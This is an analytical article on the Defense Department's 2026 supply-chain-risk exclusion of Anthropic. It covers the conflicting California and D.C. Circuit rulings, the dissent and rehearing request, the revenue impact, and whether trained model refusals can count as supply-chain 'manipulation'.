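By early 2026 Anthropic had passed its 18-month vetting, and it had held a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million since July 2025. The dispute was over the any-lawful-use clause. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told chief executive Dario Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept it. If the company refused, he said he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. An Anthropic executive at the meeting said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and raised no concern about its security. The government did not dispute her account.

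Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, the President ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

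Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA took Claude off USAi, its shared testing platform, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model because its use was now prohibited. An authorizing official would normally make that decision, but the President had already made it in his post.

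The formal justification came afterwards. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, signed a four-page risk memo. On Tuesday Hegseth signed determinations under two laws. On Thursday the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September, and to write the ban into contractors' agreements.

One of the laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from 2011 and covers the department's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal procurement and normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond. But according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action.

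| Action | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The President's post, 27 February | Any federal agency from using Anthropic's technology | A California court has blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic | The same court struck it down, and the government concedes that no statute allowed it |
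| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | The same court found it unlawful |
| Exclusion under the 2018 act, 3 March | Anthropic's products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department | In force, after an appeals court in Washington upheld it |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes no adverse finding by DCSA or FedRAMP in these events. Before the end of February, the department's records contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic. The company's clearance and security approvals did not protect it, because officials could exclude it without first revoking them.

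### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the dispute went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She suspended the President's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against the government on nearly every claim on 27 August.

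Judge Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Michael's memo said that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have acted even if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything publicly. Lin rejected that argument partly because the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years. The government had also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin noted that, by this reasoning, the company couldn't have avoided the designation even by accepting the clause.

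The designation also failed under section 3252 itself, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin read the law as being about covert acts, and Anthropic had argued for its contract terms openly. The department also skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the one on Anthropic while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and his six identical letters didn't mention any.

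The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, he omitted that claim from his next declaration. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The government argued instead that a future version of Claude might arrive "poisoned". She answered that many technology suppliers could try the same, and pointed to the department's own testing.

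Her ruling leaves the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, so the department could have dropped Claude without a designation. The designation mattered because it also affected other companies' contracts.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while the case ran. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the department's AI supply during an active conflict. The court accepted that Anthropic would suffer some harm it could never recover because, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, the government cannot be made to pay damages for such losses if the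 company later wins. Exclusion can therefore cost a supplier money for months even if a court eventually finds it unlawful.

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that all of these words implied bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held instead that to manipulate a product means to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, whatever the supplier's reasons. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because the training controls what the product does.

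*DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState, reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" and credited the company with "noble intentions".

According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. It didn't need to find that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. "Push" overstates the company's power over Claude Gov, because the department decides when to install a new version, though Anthropic does decide what that version will refuse.

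| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply-chain risk | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | None once the model is deployed | Training it and possibly updating it |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Unlawful | Harmless, because a response would not have changed the decision |

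The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is convincing on the definition of supply-chain risk, because the two laws use different words. The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, since both courts judged the same few days in February and March. The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the exclusion and gave the department more deference because the decision concerned national security. Judge Lin, who made the California ruling, accepted that officials deserve deference but thought their conduct contradicted the fear they claimed.

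The findings on notice are also in tension. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, should have had notice and a chance to respond before the Defense Department labelled it a Chinese military company. The court refused to presume that a response would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case was willing to assume that a response from Anthropic, an American company, would have made no difference. The urgency exception in the 2018 act may explain part of the difference between the rulings.

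### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026). In her dissent, she read the same words of the 2018 act, along with its legislative history, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain manipulator as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the department thinks unreasonable. Her reading fits the act's placement of "manipulate" beside sabotage and malicious functions, though the majority could point out that Congress wrote "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list.

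On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the petition raises four issues: the meaning of the act, the skipped procedures, due process and retaliation. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

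Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision, so the exclusion remained in force.

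### What the exclusion could cost

The contract itself gave the government little leverage. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. In February 2026 Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion, so the contract was worth about 0.7% of revenue. A company growing quickly could replace that much within weeks.

Anthropic could lose far more revenue from its other customers than from the contract itself. The company estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the department. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most the contract could pay in a year.

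| | February 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $14 billion | More than $65 billion |
| The contract at its yearly maximum, $100 million | 0.7% of revenue | Less than 0.2% |
| A loss of $2 billion | 14% of revenue | About 3% |

The July figure comes from an August Reuters report that cited a single source. The loss estimate comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to make the harm look serious. The government did not rebut the estimate, though it pointed to the company's growth.

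Anthropic's estimate also assumed that Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors would stand. Suppose a consultancy gives Claude to all 1,000 of its employees, and 100 of them work on a Navy contract. The ban would have made the firm drop Claude for everyone, while the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers only the work of those 100. The firm might still drop Claude everywhere, because otherwise it would have to run two assistants and be able to show that no Navy work had gone through Claude. Anthropic would then lose ten times as many users as the order requires.

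Some customers did react this way before the California court intervened. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for a way to end it. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and investors raised similar worries.

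A group of trade associations told the California court that contractors among their members had no clear guidance on products already made partly with Claude's help. A company that used Claude to write part of a logistics programme last year may not know whether it has to rewrite that code before selling the programme to the Army. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government "only had to win once" to create this risk, because contractors must obey the surviving exclusion even though a court has thrown out the other.

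By these figures, Anthropic's revenue more than quadrupled between February and July. Judge Lin gave little weight to its growth after March because her order had already blocked the widest measures. That reasoning is fair for those measures, but the exclusion under the 2018 act was in force throughout those months, so it evidently did not cripple the company. Nobody knows how much faster Anthropic would have grown without it.

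The pressure also didn't achieve its immediate purpose, since Anthropic had not publicly accepted the clause by late November, nine months after the deadline. The pressure may have had more effect on other labs. Judge Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and a rival considering a refusal would have noticed. OpenAI accepted the clause within hours of the designation, and eight companies signed similar terms in May. It is unclear how much Anthropic's example influenced them, because Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

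### What the government still wanted from Anthropic

The government also depended on Anthropic while it was excluding the company. Hegseth's post called Claude a security risk but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The President threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Six months is a long time to keep a product that might sabotage a military operation, but a more reasonable time to replace software that people use every day.

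The two sides also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Judge Lin thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company. If so, they were using the designation as a bargaining tool, which would explain why they cared so little about its legal grounds.

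Officials also took an interest in Mythos, the cybersecurity model Anthropic announced in April. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office began setting up procedures for agencies to use the model. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together.

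NASA could use the model early because the California court had already blocked the government-wide ban. The other early user, the National Security Agency (NSA), belongs to the Defense Department, which was supposed to be removing every Anthropic product under an order that the D.C. Circuit had just left in place. The NSA may have relied on the 180-day transition, although adopting a new model seems inconsistent with phasing out its supplier.

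This is good evidence that officials valued the model, but it doesn't prove they couldn't manage without it. Anthropic was offering help at no charge, and most of the detail comes from the company's own declarations. Judge Lin gave the evidence weight because the government didn't explain why it sought help from a company it called an intolerable risk. The department apparently also hadn't finished removing Claude by late September, more than three weeks after the 180-day deadline, since the Associated Press reported that the D.C. Circuit's ruling let the removal continue.

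Dependence didn't stop the government from using other powers against Anthropic. In June, an export-control order led the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and another model, which affected the public directly, whereas the supply-chain exclusion affected Anthropic's commercial business only through its customers' choices.

### Whether a refusal is a security risk

The department's best argument is that a buyer need not rely on a supplier that may refuse. If a command built its intelligence software around Claude, and next year's model declined a kind of lawful task that this year's performs, the command would have to keep an ageing model or replace it in the middle of its work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with the President, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects that Judge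 Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Buying from someone else doesn't entirely solve that problem, because a model can be built into another company's product. Ending Anthropic's own contract would have left Claude in software the department bought from Palantir and others, as the department argued in California. Judge Lin answered that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned this and that the ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontractors. The second answer is only partly convincing, because those rules exempt off-the-shelf products and the government would first need grounds to debar Anthropic.

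Still, the department could have told its contractors to keep Claude out of particular mission systems. The reliability argument supports a rule like that much better than it supports a ban covering a contractor's routine paperwork for the Navy.

The industry objects that ordinary product restrictions have become grounds for exclusion. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. A drone maker, for example, might program its aircraft to stay away from airports. Under the majority's definitions, the company controls how the drone works and denies the buyer a function, so the department could treat the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argues in its petition that the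 ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, so a supplier whose only limit is a sentence in a licence may fall outside the definition. The secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding on milder measures, which suggests courts won't examine such findings very closely.

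AI labs are more exposed to exclusion than most suppliers because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI appears to fit the majority's definition as well as Anthropic does, because it also uses safety training and software that blocks requests. The department signed a contract with OpenAI and excluded Anthropic, so the legal definition did not decide which lab it excluded. This makes the government's claim that the case has no broad significance hard to accept.

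The ruling gives labs a reason to train government variants that refuse less. A lab might also try to put its limits in the contract instead of the model, as Anthropic did with its two bans on Claude Gov. The department excluded the company anyway, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision because of the other things Claude had been trained to refuse.
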